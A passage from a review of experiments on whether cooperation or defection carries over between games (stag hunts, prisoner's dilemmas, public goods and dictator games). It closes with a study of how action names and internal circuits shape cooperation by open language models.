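| Stag hunt (T = 10), dilemma (T = 30), stag hunt | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| Dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma | 10% | 63% | 12% |
| Stag hunt (T = 15), dilemma (T = 25), stag hunt | 68% | 5% | 67% |

Behaviour followed the current payoffs almost completely. Groups that had cooperated in 99% of their choices in the stag hunt cooperated in 7% after the switch to the dilemma's payoffs. There was no sign of carry-over in the first round after the switch either, where a brief effect could be hidden by averages over the whole stage. With T = 30, 40% of students coming from the stag hunt cooperated in their first dilemma round, compared with 60% of students who started with the dilemma. With T = 25, the figures were 28% and 43%. If anything, students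 coming from the stag hunt cooperated less, though with so few groups this could be chance.

Duffy and Fehr saw signs of a precedent in only two groups, and in both the precedent was a failure to cooperate. One was the group described earlier that started with the dilemma and may have been unusually wary. The other started with the stag hunt, and seven of its ten members cooperated in the first round, so unusual caution is a less likely explanation. Cooperation then fell to 24% over the first stage. Only one member cooperated when the dilemma began, compared with three or four in the other groups that made the same switch. When the stag hunt returned, the group's cooperation rate was just 11%.

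Individual differences persisted across games. Students who cooperated in the first round of the session were about 15 to 28 percentage points more likely than others to cooperate when the game changed, controlling for their beliefs about the group. The amount of cooperation students had met in the stag hunt had no detectable effect on their first choice in the dilemma. This seems to fit Al-Ubaydli's explanation better than precedent, and it conflicts with Cooper and Van Huyck's finding on first choices.

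Chang (2024), in *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also reversed the order, but with two prisoner's dilemmas. The games had a continuation probability of 0.75 and differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation, which was 48 in the easy game and 32 in the hard one. A lone defector earned 50, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. By the earlier formula, the continuation probability must be at least 2/25, or 0.08, for cooperation to be an equilibrium in the easy game and 18/25, or 0.72, in the hard one, so cooperation could be an equilibrium in both. But a player choosing between Grim and constant defection does better with Grim only if the partner is at least 16% likely to play it too in the easy game, and at least 81% likely in the hard one.

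Sixteen students at Indiana University played ten repeated games of the easy version followed by ten of the hard one, and another sixteen played them in the opposite order. They changed partners after every repeated game. Chang reports that students cooperated more in the hard game if they had played the easy one first, and that this lasted, while those who began with the hard game cooperated normally in the easy one. The paper doesn't give cooperation rates or statistical tests, and each order had only two sessions, so the result is suggestive at best. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of precedent from that of practice, since students who played the hard game second had already played ten repeated games.

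Chang had another sixteen students play the easy dilemma and then a game in which partners earn the most by taking turns defecting. The two players average 70 per round if they alternate, but only 49 if both always cooperate. These students reportedly did better than others who had not played the dilemma. If so, they had learned to look for the best joint outcome rather than just repeat the action that meant cooperation in the dilemma.

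Cason and colleagues and Chang both found that success carries over to the next game but failure doesn't, whereas the only precedents that Duffy and Fehr saw were failures. These results may be compatible, because a precedent can only matter if players are unsure what to do in the next game. In the stag hunt with T = 10, students coming from the dilemma expected on average that 89% of the others would cooperate, far above the threshold of 1/2, so a history of failure couldn't stop them from cooperating. With T = 15, the threshold is 2/3, and the average expectation in the four groups that came from the dilemma ranged from 37% to 71%. In that range, a history of failure could determine whether a group cooperated.

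On this view, success appears to carry over to the next game more than failure does largely because of the order in which researchers arrange the games. Success in an easy game can improve cooperation in a hard game that follows. But if the hard game comes first, groups that fail in it move on to a game in which nearly everyone cooperates anyway, so any effect of the failure is hard to detect. A fair test would need a second game in which groups with no history sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

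Transfer was harmful in one part of Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment. Some groups played with a single value of k throughout, while others faced a new value every round. After about 40 rounds, the average choice was 5.16 in the groups with a fixed k and 4.12 in the groups with a changing k, even though only the groups with a changing k ever played the easiest game, k = 7. Students in these groups let the previous round influence their next choice regardless of how different the two games were. Cooper and Van Huyck conjecture that an obvious break between two games prompts people to think about general principles, whereas constant change encourages a more mechanical response. But an obvious break can't be enough by itself, because Duffy and Fehr printed one payoff table in red and the other in black, and their students still didn't carry cooperation into the dilemma.

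### Why did cooperation carry over in one experiment and not the other?

Knez and Camerer's students brought cooperation from a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, and Duffy and Fehr's did not. In the first round of the dilemma, 71% of Knez and Camerer's students chose the most cooperative action, compared with 40% of Duffy and Fehr's. The temptation to defect doesn't explain the difference. If players use only the highest and lowest numbers in Knez and Camerer's dilemma, the four possible payoffs are $0.90, $1.50, $2.10 and $2.70. In Duffy and Fehr's dilemma with T = 30, they are 0, 10, 20 and 30. Both sets are evenly spaced, so defecting brings the same relative gains and losses in each.

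The size of the change between games doesn't explain when a precedent carries over either. Duffy and Fehr expected precedents to be stronger when the two values of T were closer together. Both groups that showed a precedent of failure played the closer pair of games, but a precedent of success carried over in neither pair.

Shared action labels don't explain when a precedent transfers in these studies. Duffy and Fehr called the two actions X and Y in both games, but their students ignored the matching labels. Cooper and Van Huyck found transfer between games with no labels in common.

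The games also differed in length. Knez and Camerer's dilemma lasted exactly five rounds, while Duffy and Fehr's could always continue for another round. In theory, a precedent should have carried over more easily in Duffy and Fehr's game, because mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium when the end is uncertain, and a precedent can help players settle on it. Ahn and colleagues saw more cooperation after success even in dilemmas that people played only once.

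The remaining difference, how partners were matched, seems to be the best explanation. Knez and Camerer's students kept the same partner for both games, so each had direct evidence about the one person whose choices mattered. Duffy and Fehr's students changed partners every round and had to rely on the whole group. A student who thinks each of the others is 90% likely to cooperate can be 90% confident in a fixed partner, but only 39% confident that all nine others will cooperate. The most direct support comes from Ahn and colleagues, who found that past success had its strongest effect when people had played the earlier games repeatedly with the same person rather than with randomly chosen ones. Cason and colleagues' finding that spillover was weaker after a change of group is also consistent with this explanation.

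Some spillovers occur without a fixed partner, since Chang's students changed partners between games, and Peysakhovich and Rand found effects on how people treat strangers. But Chang's students kept the same partner throughout each repeated game, so a cooperative opening move could benefit them in later rounds.

Knowing in advance that the game could change may also have mattered. Duffy and Fehr showed students both payoff tables at the start and warned them that the game could change. Their students could see that others cooperated in the stag hunt because it was in their interest, and that it would no longer be if the game changed. When it did, students who had just seen almost everyone cooperate expected only 49% to do so in the next round. Knez and Camerer's students learned about the second game only after the first had ended, and 83% of them expected their partner to keep cooperating.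 Running Duffy and Fehr's games with fixed pairs, once with both tables announced in advance and once without, would show how much the pairing and the advance notice each contribute.

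## Do people keep habits of cooperation or defection when the rules and partners change?

The students in Knez and Camerer's experiment carried cooperation into a new game, but each kept the same partner and had good reason to expect more cooperation from that person. If experience also shapes people's own dispositions, it should change how they treat strangers.

Peysakhovich and Rand tested this with two sets of rules for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under both, two cooperators earned 4 units each per round and two defectors earned 1 each. The cooperative rules had a temptation payoff T of 5 and a continuation probability δ of 7/8, while the uncooperative rules had a T of 6 and a δ of 1/8. As shown earlier, only the cooperative rules could sustain cooperation.

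The first experiment took place at Harvard in 2012, with 96 people in six sessions. One group played 10 games under the cooperative rules, and the other played 45 very short games under the uncooperative rules. Everyone played just over 50 rounds in total, with a new partner for each game. People cooperated in 71% of their choices under the cooperative rules and 15% under the uncooperative ones. Groups that cooperate earn more, and people with more money might give more away, so Peysakhovich and Rand gave the uncooperative group a larger starting sum. The cooperative group finished this stage with an average of 206 units, compared with 231 for the uncooperative group.

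Participants then played one-shot public goods, trust, dictator and ultimatum games, without learning any results between games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 units, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. The table shows the average share of the available money that people gave away. First movers in the trust game could only give everything or nothing, so for them the table shows the share of people who gave.

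| Decision | After uncooperative rules | After cooperative rules | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods contribution | 26.2% | 39.5% | 13.3 |
| Trust game, first move | 46.2% | 54.6% | 8.4 |
| Trust game, amount returned | 22.1% | 33.7% | 11.6 |
| Dictator game | 9.5% | 22.7% | 13.2 |
| Ultimatum offer | 35.0% | 38.3% | 3.3 |

Every difference except the one for the first move in the trust game was statistically significant. The effect on ultimatum offers was small, perhaps because even a selfish proposer has to offer something to avoid rejection.

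The significance levels should be read with caution because Peysakhovich and Rand assigned whole sessions to a set of rules, and people in the same session influence each other. There are only 20 ways to choose three sessions out of six, so a simple permutation test on the session averages could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if average generosity had been higher in every cooperative session than in every uncooperative one. The much smaller p-values in the paper depend on further statistical assumptions. Stronger evidence comes from Peysakhovich and Rand's online replication, in which 237 people each played separately.

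### Preferences or beliefs?

The change was partly in people's beliefs. After the uncooperative rules, people expected a trusted partner to send back an average of 33 of the 150 units available, compared with 48 after the cooperative rules. Both groups were about right, as the shares in the table come to 33 and 51 units. Those who expected less were predicting the behaviour of others who had just played the same uncooperative games.

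Such predictions can't explain the gap in dictator giving, because the recipient makes no move, but a low opinion of the recipient could. Peysakhovich and Rand offer two pieces of evidence against this. The first comes from the trust game, where the second player's decision counts only if the first player has handed over money. The second player therefore knows that the partner was willing to trust, and has less reason to doubt the partner's character. If such doubts explained the results, the rules should have affected returns in the trust game much less than they affected dictator giving, but the two effects were about the same size.

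The second is the online experiment, in which the recipients had taken no part in the earlier games. Everyone played under the same rules, with a δ of 0.8, but some participants played four games against people who had chosen tit for tat, and others played four against people who had chosen always to defect. Those who had met cooperative partners then gave away 27.4% of their money, and those who had met defectors gave 16.5%. Meeting defectors was apparently enough to make people less generous, even under rules that could sustain cooperation. However, those who met defectors presumably also earned less, and Peysakhovich and Rand don't mention a larger starting sum to make up for it this time.

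Using outsiders as recipients also doesn't completely rule out beliefs as an explanation, because people may have become more pessimistic about everyone. Peysakhovich and Rand asked participants to rate their agreement that "most people can be trusted" from 1 to 5. In the laboratory, the average was 2.7 after the uncooperative rules and 3.1 after the cooperative ones, and the gap was the same size online. They argue that this question measures people's own prosociality as well as their beliefs about others. Still, someone who has come to think most people are untrustworthy might well give less to a stranger for that reason, and Peysakhovich and Rand accept that they can't exclude this kind of explanation.

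### Are people more willing to punish selfishness?

If people come to see cooperation as a norm, they might also pay to punish those who violate it. In a second experiment, Peysakhovich and Rand had 122 new participants, split across ten sessions, play about 40 rounds of the same dilemmas. Participants then watched others' choices in a dictator game and a prisoner's dilemma, and could spend up to 20 units on punishment, with each unit costing the target five. Those who had played under the cooperative rules spent an average of about 9 units to punish a completely selfish choice, compared with about 7 for those who had played under the uncooperative rules. They also spent less to punish people who had behaved well.

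In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) had 516 participants play a repeated public goods game, either with a central authority that punished people or with no punishment. Those who had played under the authority gave more in a later dictator game, but this experience had no significant direct effect on how much they paid to punish a selfish stranger.

Stagnaro and colleagues take this as evidence that experience creates a habit of helping rather than a belief that helping is the norm. The central authority made contributing profitable, so people could learn to contribute, but it gave them no reason to learn to punish. Peysakhovich and Rand's result instead suggests that experience does create a belief that helping is the norm.

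Both results may be right, because the first stages taught different things. In a long prisoner's dilemma, players have to deal with a defector themselves, usually by defecting in return, whereas a central authority can deal with defectors for them. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it suggests that the dispositions to retaliate and to give can change separately.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

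Both research teams explain their results with the social heuristics hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people turn behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life into automatic responses. In an unusual situation, such as an anonymous one-shot game, they follow these responses unless they stop to think and realise that they would gain more by being selfish. On this account, twenty minutes of prisoner's dilemmas can change the automatic response, and the change should have less effect on people who tend to override their first impulses.

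Peysakhovich and Rand checked this with the three puzzles mentioned earlier. Across the five decisions in the table, the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong passed on an average of about 25% after the uncooperative rules and 41% after the cooperative ones. The 31 people who got all three right passed on about 36% and 33%, so the rules had no clear effect on them.

This fits the prediction that experience affects reflective people less, but it doesn't fit the rest of the hypothesis so well. If reflection shows people that selfishness is in their interest, reflective people shouldn't be more generous than others after the uncooperative rules, yet they passed on 36% compared with 25%. Perhaps they kept the standards they came in with, but it's hard to tell with only 31 of them.

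A more direct test is to make people decide quickly. Most people in rich countries live where cooperating usually benefits them, so the hypothesis predicts that they will cooperate more when they have no time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this result for a four-person public goods game in 2012. Bouwmeester and colleagues then combined 21 preregistered replications in *Registered Replication Report* (2017). Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those who decided quickly contributed 10 percentage points more than those who had to wait, compared with 15 points in the original study. But when the researchers included everyone assigned to each condition, the results were consistent with no effect.

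Excluding people who disobeyed the time limits can create a false difference between the groups. If people who hesitate also tend to contribute less, dropping the slow ones from the hurried group raises that group's average, even though the time limit didn't change anyone's choice.

Some evidence supports the view that cooperation is an automatic response. Stagnaro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Rand of 51 studies, in which prompting people to deliberate reduced cooperation. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester failed to find the effect of intuition on cooperation in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), but noted that their online participants may have been too experienced. American workers on the platform they used reported having played a median of ten public goods games, which may have weakened the automatic response. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since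 a failed replication can always be attributed to experienced participants.

*Rethinking spontaneous giving* raises a more basic objection. A person must notice that two settings are similar before applying a habit from one to the other, and noticing this may itself take some thought. Extreme time pressure should then prevent people from using their cooperative habits, and the paper's experiments found that it did favour selfish choices.

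The failed replications count against the claim that people's first impulse is to cooperate. They provide little evidence about whether experience in one game changes generosity in the next, because their participants didn't play an earlier game under different rules. The spillover could therefore be real even if this explanation of it is wrong.

### When a rule covers only one of two games

Engl and colleagues studied spillover from an enforced rule, both while it was in force and after they removed it. Their 272 participants, in Maastricht and Zurich, played two identical public goods games side by side for 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. They could contribute up to 20 points in each game. For some groups, one of the games had a rule that anyone who contributed fewer than 20 points lost that round's income from that game.

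Almost everyone obeyed the minimum contribution rule, which raised contributions in the regulated game by 11.1 points compared with groups that had no rule. Contributions in the unregulated game rose by 3.4 points, about 30% of the increase in the regulated game. When groups voted on the minimum themselves, the increases were 8.1 and 3.1 points. Most of the spillover came from people who would have contributed something anyway and now contributed more, and the rule did not lead complete free riders to start contributing.

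Participants then played two one-shot games without any rule, first with their old group and then with strangers. In both games, people who had experienced a rule expected others to contribute more, and were willing to contribute more themselves at any level of contributions by others. Experience with a rule had therefore changed their preferences as well as their beliefs. Only people who had voted on their rule actually contributed significantly more to strangers. The strangers came from the same session and had played under the same kind of rule, so it may have been reasonable to expect more from them.

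In the comparison groups, which played without a rule, average contributions fell from about 11.5 points in the first round to between 4 and 5 in the last. These participants also ended up expecting less from others and less willing to match what others gave. People who had played under a rule mostly stayed near where they had started. The rule seems to have kept a discouraging experience from reducing their willingness to cooperate, rather than made them more cooperative than when they arrived.

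Engl and colleagues ran two further treatments with 192 new participants. In one, the required contribution rose from about 7 points to around 18. The spillover grew over the 20 rounds, whereas it had shown no clear trend when the full 20 points were compulsory from the start. This doesn't show that a gradual approach works better, because a stricter rule may have a larger effect whenever it applies, and the average spillover was only 2.0 points under the rising rule. In the other treatment, groups chose by majority vote between no minimum and the full 20 points. They nearly always chose the full 20, yet the spillover was only 0.7 points and not statistically significant, which Engl and colleagues couldn't explain.

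### The same experience in reverse order

Unlike these experiments, *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand, 2018) tested both orders of the environments. Half of the 168 participants played 25 rounds of prisoner's dilemmas with a δ of 7/8 and then 25 with a δ of 1/8, and the other half played them in the reverse order. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, and everyone played a dictator game before and after. Because the design matches exposure and uses the dictator game as the probe, it can isolate the effect of order on generosity.

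There was no sign of an order effect. In the final dictator game, people who had played the short games last gave an average of 19.6 units out of 100, and people who had played the long games last gave 19.0 (p = 0.81). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −5 to +6 units. The experiment could have missed a small order effect, but probably not one as large as the 13-point gap that Peysakhovich and Rand found between groups that had each experienced only one set of rules.

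Giving fell by 5.7 units between the first and second dictator games in both orders. Arechar and colleagues suggest that bad experiences may affect people more than good ones. They also note that cooperation in their long games was only about 55%, compared with roughly 90% in Peysakhovich and Rand's, so people may never have formed a cooperative habit. People may also give less in any second dictator game. No group played two dictator games without the dilemmas in between, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

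The first dictator game also gives a rough idea of how generous people are before any of this experience, which Peysakhovich and Rand didn't measure. Arechar and colleagues' participants began by giving about 25%, close to the 22.7% that Peysakhovich and Rand saw after the cooperative rules and far above the 9.5% after the uncooperative ones. The two studies drew participants from different universities, so the comparison is loose. But like Engl and colleagues' results, it suggests that most of the gap comes from bad experiences lowering generosity, not from good ones raising it.

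In the dilemmas themselves, behaviour depended mostly on the current rules. When the short games gave way to the long ones, cooperation jumped from 18% to 55% in a single round. When the long games gave way to the short ones, it fell only from 48% to 40% at first, then declined over the following games. This gradual decline could be a habit wearing off, but not necessarily one learned in the long games. People who started the session with the short games cooperated just as much in their first round, and their cooperation then declined too. They may have brought the habit from daily life, as Arechar and colleagues suggest.

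Order did affect how people retaliated. The researchers estimated people's strategies from their choices in the long games. Among those who played the long games first, about 26% followed Grim, which never forgives a defection, and 23% followed tit for tat, which forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. Among those who played the short games first, 8% followed Grim and 47% followed tit for tat. Perhaps these people had seen how much both players lose when both defect, or were less offended by a defection after defecting so often themselves. They also had 25 more rounds of practice, which could have had the same effect.

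Average cooperation in the long games hardly differed between the orders, so a researcher who looked only at that average would have missed the change. The average could also hide differences between individuals. People who gave something in the first dictator game cooperated more than others in the short games, but not in the long ones, where even selfish people have a reason to cooperate.

### How long do the effects last?

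Peysakhovich and Rand's participants played the one-shot games immediately after the dilemmas and got no feedback between decisions. Their results therefore show how people behave minutes later, before any new experience could change their behavior. Engl et al. and Arechar et al. also took their final measurements in the same session.

When people do get feedback, the effects can disappear quickly. Peysakhovich and Rand describe two earlier experiments, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which participants moved from repeated dilemmas that could sustain cooperation to ones that couldn't. After the change, cooperation started somewhat high but soon fell to a very low level. The effects of other kinds of experience may last longer. According to Peysakhovich and Rand, Herz and Taubinsky found that playing in highly competitive markets caused a large and persistent drop in people's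 concern for fairness in the ultimatum game.

There is much less evidence beyond a single session. In *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) had the same people visit the laboratory twice. On each visit, participants decided whether to share money with anonymous strangers, and then how much of their earnings to donate to charity in private, as McAuliffe explains in *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* They shared and donated less the second time. The preprint, *Longitudinal Evidence that Experience with Anonymous Interactions Reduces Intuitive Cooperation*, reports that they cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperating could benefit them. This makes it less likely that they had simply become less cooperative in general.

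Participants had apparently learned on their first visit that nobody would praise them for being generous or criticise them for being selfish, and remembered it. McAuliffe leaves open whether they had formed a new habit or thought more carefully the second time. The difference matters because a selfish habit might spread outside the laboratory, whereas someone who has only learned that the laboratory is anonymous has no reason to become less generous elsewhere.

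*The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* reports the experiment with the longest gap between measurements, seven months. In it, 129 economics students played a dictator game in the first week of their first year and again at the end of that year. They gave much less the second time. The researchers attributed this to learning, but it is hard to credit the change to one short game when so much else had happened in between, including two terms of economics.

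These two longer studies show that generosity in the laboratory can fall between visits. They don't show that the effect of a particular experience of cooperation or betrayal lasts that long, because neither study assigned some people to a cooperative environment and others to an uncooperative one, then compared them on a later day. Peysakhovich and Rand did not vary the length of the first stage, so their results can't show whether two hours of defection would have a larger or more lasting effect than twenty minutes.

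They argue that even brief effects could matter outside the laboratory. People who live under the same institutions have the same experience every day, so its effects have little time to fade. When a new situation has several equilibria, even a short-lived habit can lock a group into one of them by changing its opening moves.

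## Which features of one environment carry over to the next?

An agent can carry what it learned in one game into another only if it treats the two as alike in some respect. The games may have the same action names or similar payoffs. The agent may also expect new partners to act like old ones, fall back on a routine such as taking turns, or reason about the new game as it did about the last. These influences are hard to separate in an experiment because any two games are usually alike in several of these ways.

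### Routines

Bednar, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games*, studied routines with 212 students at the University of Michigan. Forty-eight students played a single game with one partner, and the rest played two different games at the same time, each with a different partner. Everyone kept the same partners for at least 200 rounds.

In all four games, two cooperators earned 7 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earned 10, a lone cooperator 2, and two defectors 4 each. In Strong Alternation, a lone defector earned 14 and a lone cooperator 4, so partners who took turns defecting averaged 9 each. Weak Alternation lowered the lone defector's earnings to 11, so taking turns averaged 7.5 each, only slightly more than cooperating. In the Self Interest game, two defectors earned 10 each, the best outcome for both.

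Students who played only one game took turns in 71% of rounds in Strong Alternation and almost always defected in Self Interest. In Weak Alternation they had no dominant routine, taking turns in 36% of rounds and both cooperating in 33%. When students played Weak Alternation alongside a second game, they took turns in it 37% of the time if the other game was Strong Alternation and 18% if it was the dilemma (p = 0.12). Both players cooperated 11% of the time alongside Strong Alternation and 31% alongside the dilemma (p = 0.022). Neither routine became much more common than when students played Weak Alternation alone, so the second game seems to have preserved the routine that suited it and made the other less common.

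The dilemma also changed with the game beside it:

| How students played the dilemma | Took turns | Both defected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 15% | 18% |
| With Strong Alternation | 21% | 23% |
| With Weak Alternation | 9% | 39% |
| With Self Interest | 5% | 46% |

Pairs that carried turn-taking over to the dilemma would average 6 per round, less than the 7 they would earn by cooperating. But the evidence that pairs did this is weak. The difference in turn-taking between Strong Alternation and the other two games has one-sided p-values of 0.10 and 0.18.

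Bednar and colleagues also expected a second game to use up attention. Across the three harder games, students reached the best joint outcome in 54% of rounds when they played one game and 36% when they played two. To separate this mental load from spillover, the researchers needed a measure of how demanding each game is. They used the entropy of its outcomes,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of rounds that ended in each of the four possible outcomes. H is 0 if every round ends the same way, and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. It was 0.02 for Self Interest, 1.68 for both the dilemma and Strong Alternation, and 1.98 for Weak Alternation. If load were all that mattered, the easy Self Interest game should have disturbed the dilemma least. Mutual defection was in fact most common alongside it, which suggests that students carried defection over. Bednar and colleagues attribute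 the defection alongside Weak Alternation to load instead.

Entropy is a questionable measure of difficulty, though. Two players who take turns perfectly have an entropy of 1, although their next move is predictable. By decision time, Strong Alternation was the most demanding game, at 2.72 seconds per round compared with 1.24 for Weak Alternation. Yet students defected less in the dilemma when they played it alongside Strong Alternation than alongside either of the other games.

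The published version, *Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games*, reports that strategies spread from games with low entropy to games with high entropy, but not the other way. Bednar and colleagues cite an experiment by Savikhin and Sheremeta that fits this pattern. Cooperating in a public goods game made people overbid less in a contest they played at the same time, but the contest didn't affect their contributions in the public goods game. The experiment by Cason and colleagues fits less well, because success in the median game spread to the minimum game only when people played the two in sequence.

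Some of these spillovers may also have a simpler explanation, which is that students got used to pressing the button in one position. The payoff tables list the cooperative action first in all four games, and in the sample instructions it is the top button, labelled A, in both games shown. A student who got used to pressing the bottom button in Self Interest and kept pressing it in the dilemma would seem to have learned to be selfish. Swapping the buttons in one of the games would have tested this.

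When people start two games at the same time, it is also hard to tell which game influenced the other. In *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (Liu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018), each participant played one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one partner and continued the old game with the other. When the games were the dilemma and an alternation game, people applied strategies from the old game to the new one. Because people had played the old game first and for 100 more rounds, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from that of exposure.

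In the earlier experiment, playing Self Interest was associated with more defection in the dilemma. This time, people who played it as either their old or their new game reached efficient outcomes in the dilemma and the alternation games more often than the control groups did. Perhaps the later participants benefited from having 100 rounds to settle into one game before learning another.

### Expectations about partners

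A player may instead carry over a belief about how other people behave. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) describes a model in which a player groups several situations together and learns only how others behave on average across the group. The player then chooses the best response to that average in every situation in the group. In an analogy-based expectation equilibrium, all players do this and their averages are correct, so more experience of the same kind gives nobody a reason to change.

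Suppose players keep meeting strangers, and a share q of their games are stag hunts with T = 15, while the rest are prisoner's dilemmas with T = 25. If they lump the two together, then in both games they expect

q × (cooperation in stag hunts) + (1 − q) × (cooperation in dilemmas).

Suppose everyone defects in the dilemmas and cooperates in the stag hunts. The average level of cooperation is then q, the share of games that are stag hunts. Cooperating in a stag hunt is the better choice only if the expected level of cooperation is at least 2/3. If half of the games are stag hunts, players expect 50% cooperation, so they defect even in stag hunts, where all their partners would have cooperated. Once everyone does this, cooperation falls to zero. If 70% of the games are stag hunts, cooperation in them can survive.

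The average weights each game by how often players meet it, so common games dominate expectations about rare ones. The formula doesn't include the order of the games. Order can still matter when q is above 2/3, because universal defection is then also an equilibrium, and early play could determine which of the two equilibria a group reaches. Jehiel notes that the path of learning depends on how people play at first and on whether they discard old observations.

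Lumping can also make players choose worse actions indefinitely. Jehiel gives a general example with two games, and the following numbers fit it. In the first game, action a always earns 3, while b earns 4 against a and 1 against b. In the second game, the roles of a and b are reversed. Both games are equally common, and everyone plays a in the first and b in the second. A player who lumps the games expects opponents to play a and b equally often, and so expects b to earn 2.5 in the first game. This is less than the 3 from a, so the player sticks with a. But everyone else plays a in that game too, so b would have earned 4.

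Huck, Jehiel and Rutter (2011), in *Feedback spillover and analogy-based expectations*, tested this in an experiment with several games. When participants saw only how their opponents had played on average across the games, their behaviour settled into an analogy-based expectation equilibrium. When participants saw the results for each game separately, some learned to treat the games differently and others still lumped them together, depending on how accessibly the information was presented. How researchers report results to participants can therefore create a spillover.

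The students in Duffy and Fehr's experiment don't seem to have treated the games as the same, since those who had just played the prisoner's dilemma still expected most of the others to cooperate in the easier stag hunt. They probably found the games easier to tell apart because they played each one in a long block and knew both payoff tables in advance.

Beliefs can also concern one particular partner. In Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues (2012), *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose most if neither does. People did better at a game when they played it second rather than first. Practice alone could explain this, but the researchers concluded that the trust partners had built up in the first game was a key factor.

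*Reciprocal Trust Mediates Deep Transfer of Learning Between Games of Strategic Interaction* (2013) distinguishes deep from surface similarities between two games played in sequence. Deep similarities helped players carry the best solution over to the second game. Surface similarities helped when they pointed towards the best solution and hurt when they pointed towards a worse one.

Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez (2015), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction*, reproduced people's behaviour in both games with a single computer model. In the model, trust depends on how the two players have treated each other, and it changes what the simulated player finds rewarding. They concluded that the games and the players' individual traits can't fully explain the transfer, and that the relationship between the players is also needed. If so, much of the transfer may be a precedent between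 two people rather than a disposition that either would show towards a stranger. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Game-Specific and Player-Specific Knowledge Combine to Drive Transfer of Learning*, proposed to test this by changing the partner between games. Their model predicted that some transfer would remain, but less than with the same partner.

### Ways of reasoning

People sometimes learn how to approach a game without learning which action to choose. Cooper and Van Huyck describe an experiment by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt in which people moved between versions of a game that they could solve by repeatedly ruling out bad choices. They began the new version no better than beginners but improved faster, so measuring only the first round would have shown no transfer.

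How a game is described can determine whether reasoning carries over to the next one. Cooper and Kagel found that experience with one signalling game, in which a player's action reveals private information, sometimes helped people in the next game and sometimes hurt them. They later traced the difference to whether the instructions described the games abstractly or in a meaningful context.

The students in Cooper and Van Huyck's experiment, who had learned to aim for the best joint outcome in stag hunts, applied that principle to number games whose actions didn't correspond to those in the stag hunts. But each student stayed with the same seven others and knew that they had played the stag hunts too. The students may have kept aiming for the best joint outcome partly because they expected the others to have learned to do the same.

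When the number games kept changing, students seem to have carried over actions instead of a principle. Cooper and Van Huyck describe this with a learning model in which a player becomes more likely to repeat a choice each time it earns a payoff. A payoff from a different game counts 1 − σ times as much, where σ measures how different the player thinks the games are. The player learns only from the current game if σ is 1, and equally from all games if σ is 0.

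The students behaved as if σ hardly depended on how different two games were, which is close to the lumping Jehiel describes. They got better at telling the games apart over 42 rounds, but the changing games still made it hard to coordinate. In the last rounds, they missed the number they were trying to match by an average of 0.49, compared with 0.05 for students who played a single game throughout.

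Payoff structure can also shape what simulated agents carry over. *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* trained neural-network agents on one of seven classes of games and then tested them on classes they hadn't seen. Agents cooperated more in new games when their earlier games had rewarded cooperation more strongly than competition. Agents that had first played prisoner's dilemmas or zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, earned less in every class tested.

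### Action names in language models

The prisoner's dilemma appears many times in a language model's training text, so the words in a prompt may trigger a response that has little to do with the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested this with four open models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, answering each time with only the name of an action. The researchers then changed the prompt in steps while keeping the same strategic structure. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

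| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without a hint stating the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description, no name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

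The three larger models nearly always cooperated when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, but cooperated about half the time or less when they were called Circle and Square. The smallest model instead defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated more when it didn't, which suggests that it had learned to associate the name with defection.

These averages come from only three to five runs per condition and vary a lot. They also depend on how each answer is selected. When the researchers always took the most probable answer instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round even with Circle and Square.

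Even in the named dilemma, the larger models soon defected too when paired with Llama-3-8B, so the action names didn't make them cooperate unconditionally. Asking models to reason before answering also reduced cooperation, and Llama-3-70B then defected almost every time.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause inside the models by estimating what answer each layer would give. In Llama-3-8B, the earlier layers leaned towards defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 0.39. With Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared. Adding a fixed vector to this model's internal activity also made it more cooperative in the dilemma. But in a stag hunt, the same vector moved it away from the cooperative action and towards the safe one, so it doesn't seem to represent a general disposition to cooperate.

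Llama-3-70B had the highest final probability of cooperation of the three models compared in the paper, 0.82, yet it was the one that defected almost every time after reasoning. This contradicts the paper's claim that the size of the drop in the last layer matches how cooperative each model is when it reasons first.

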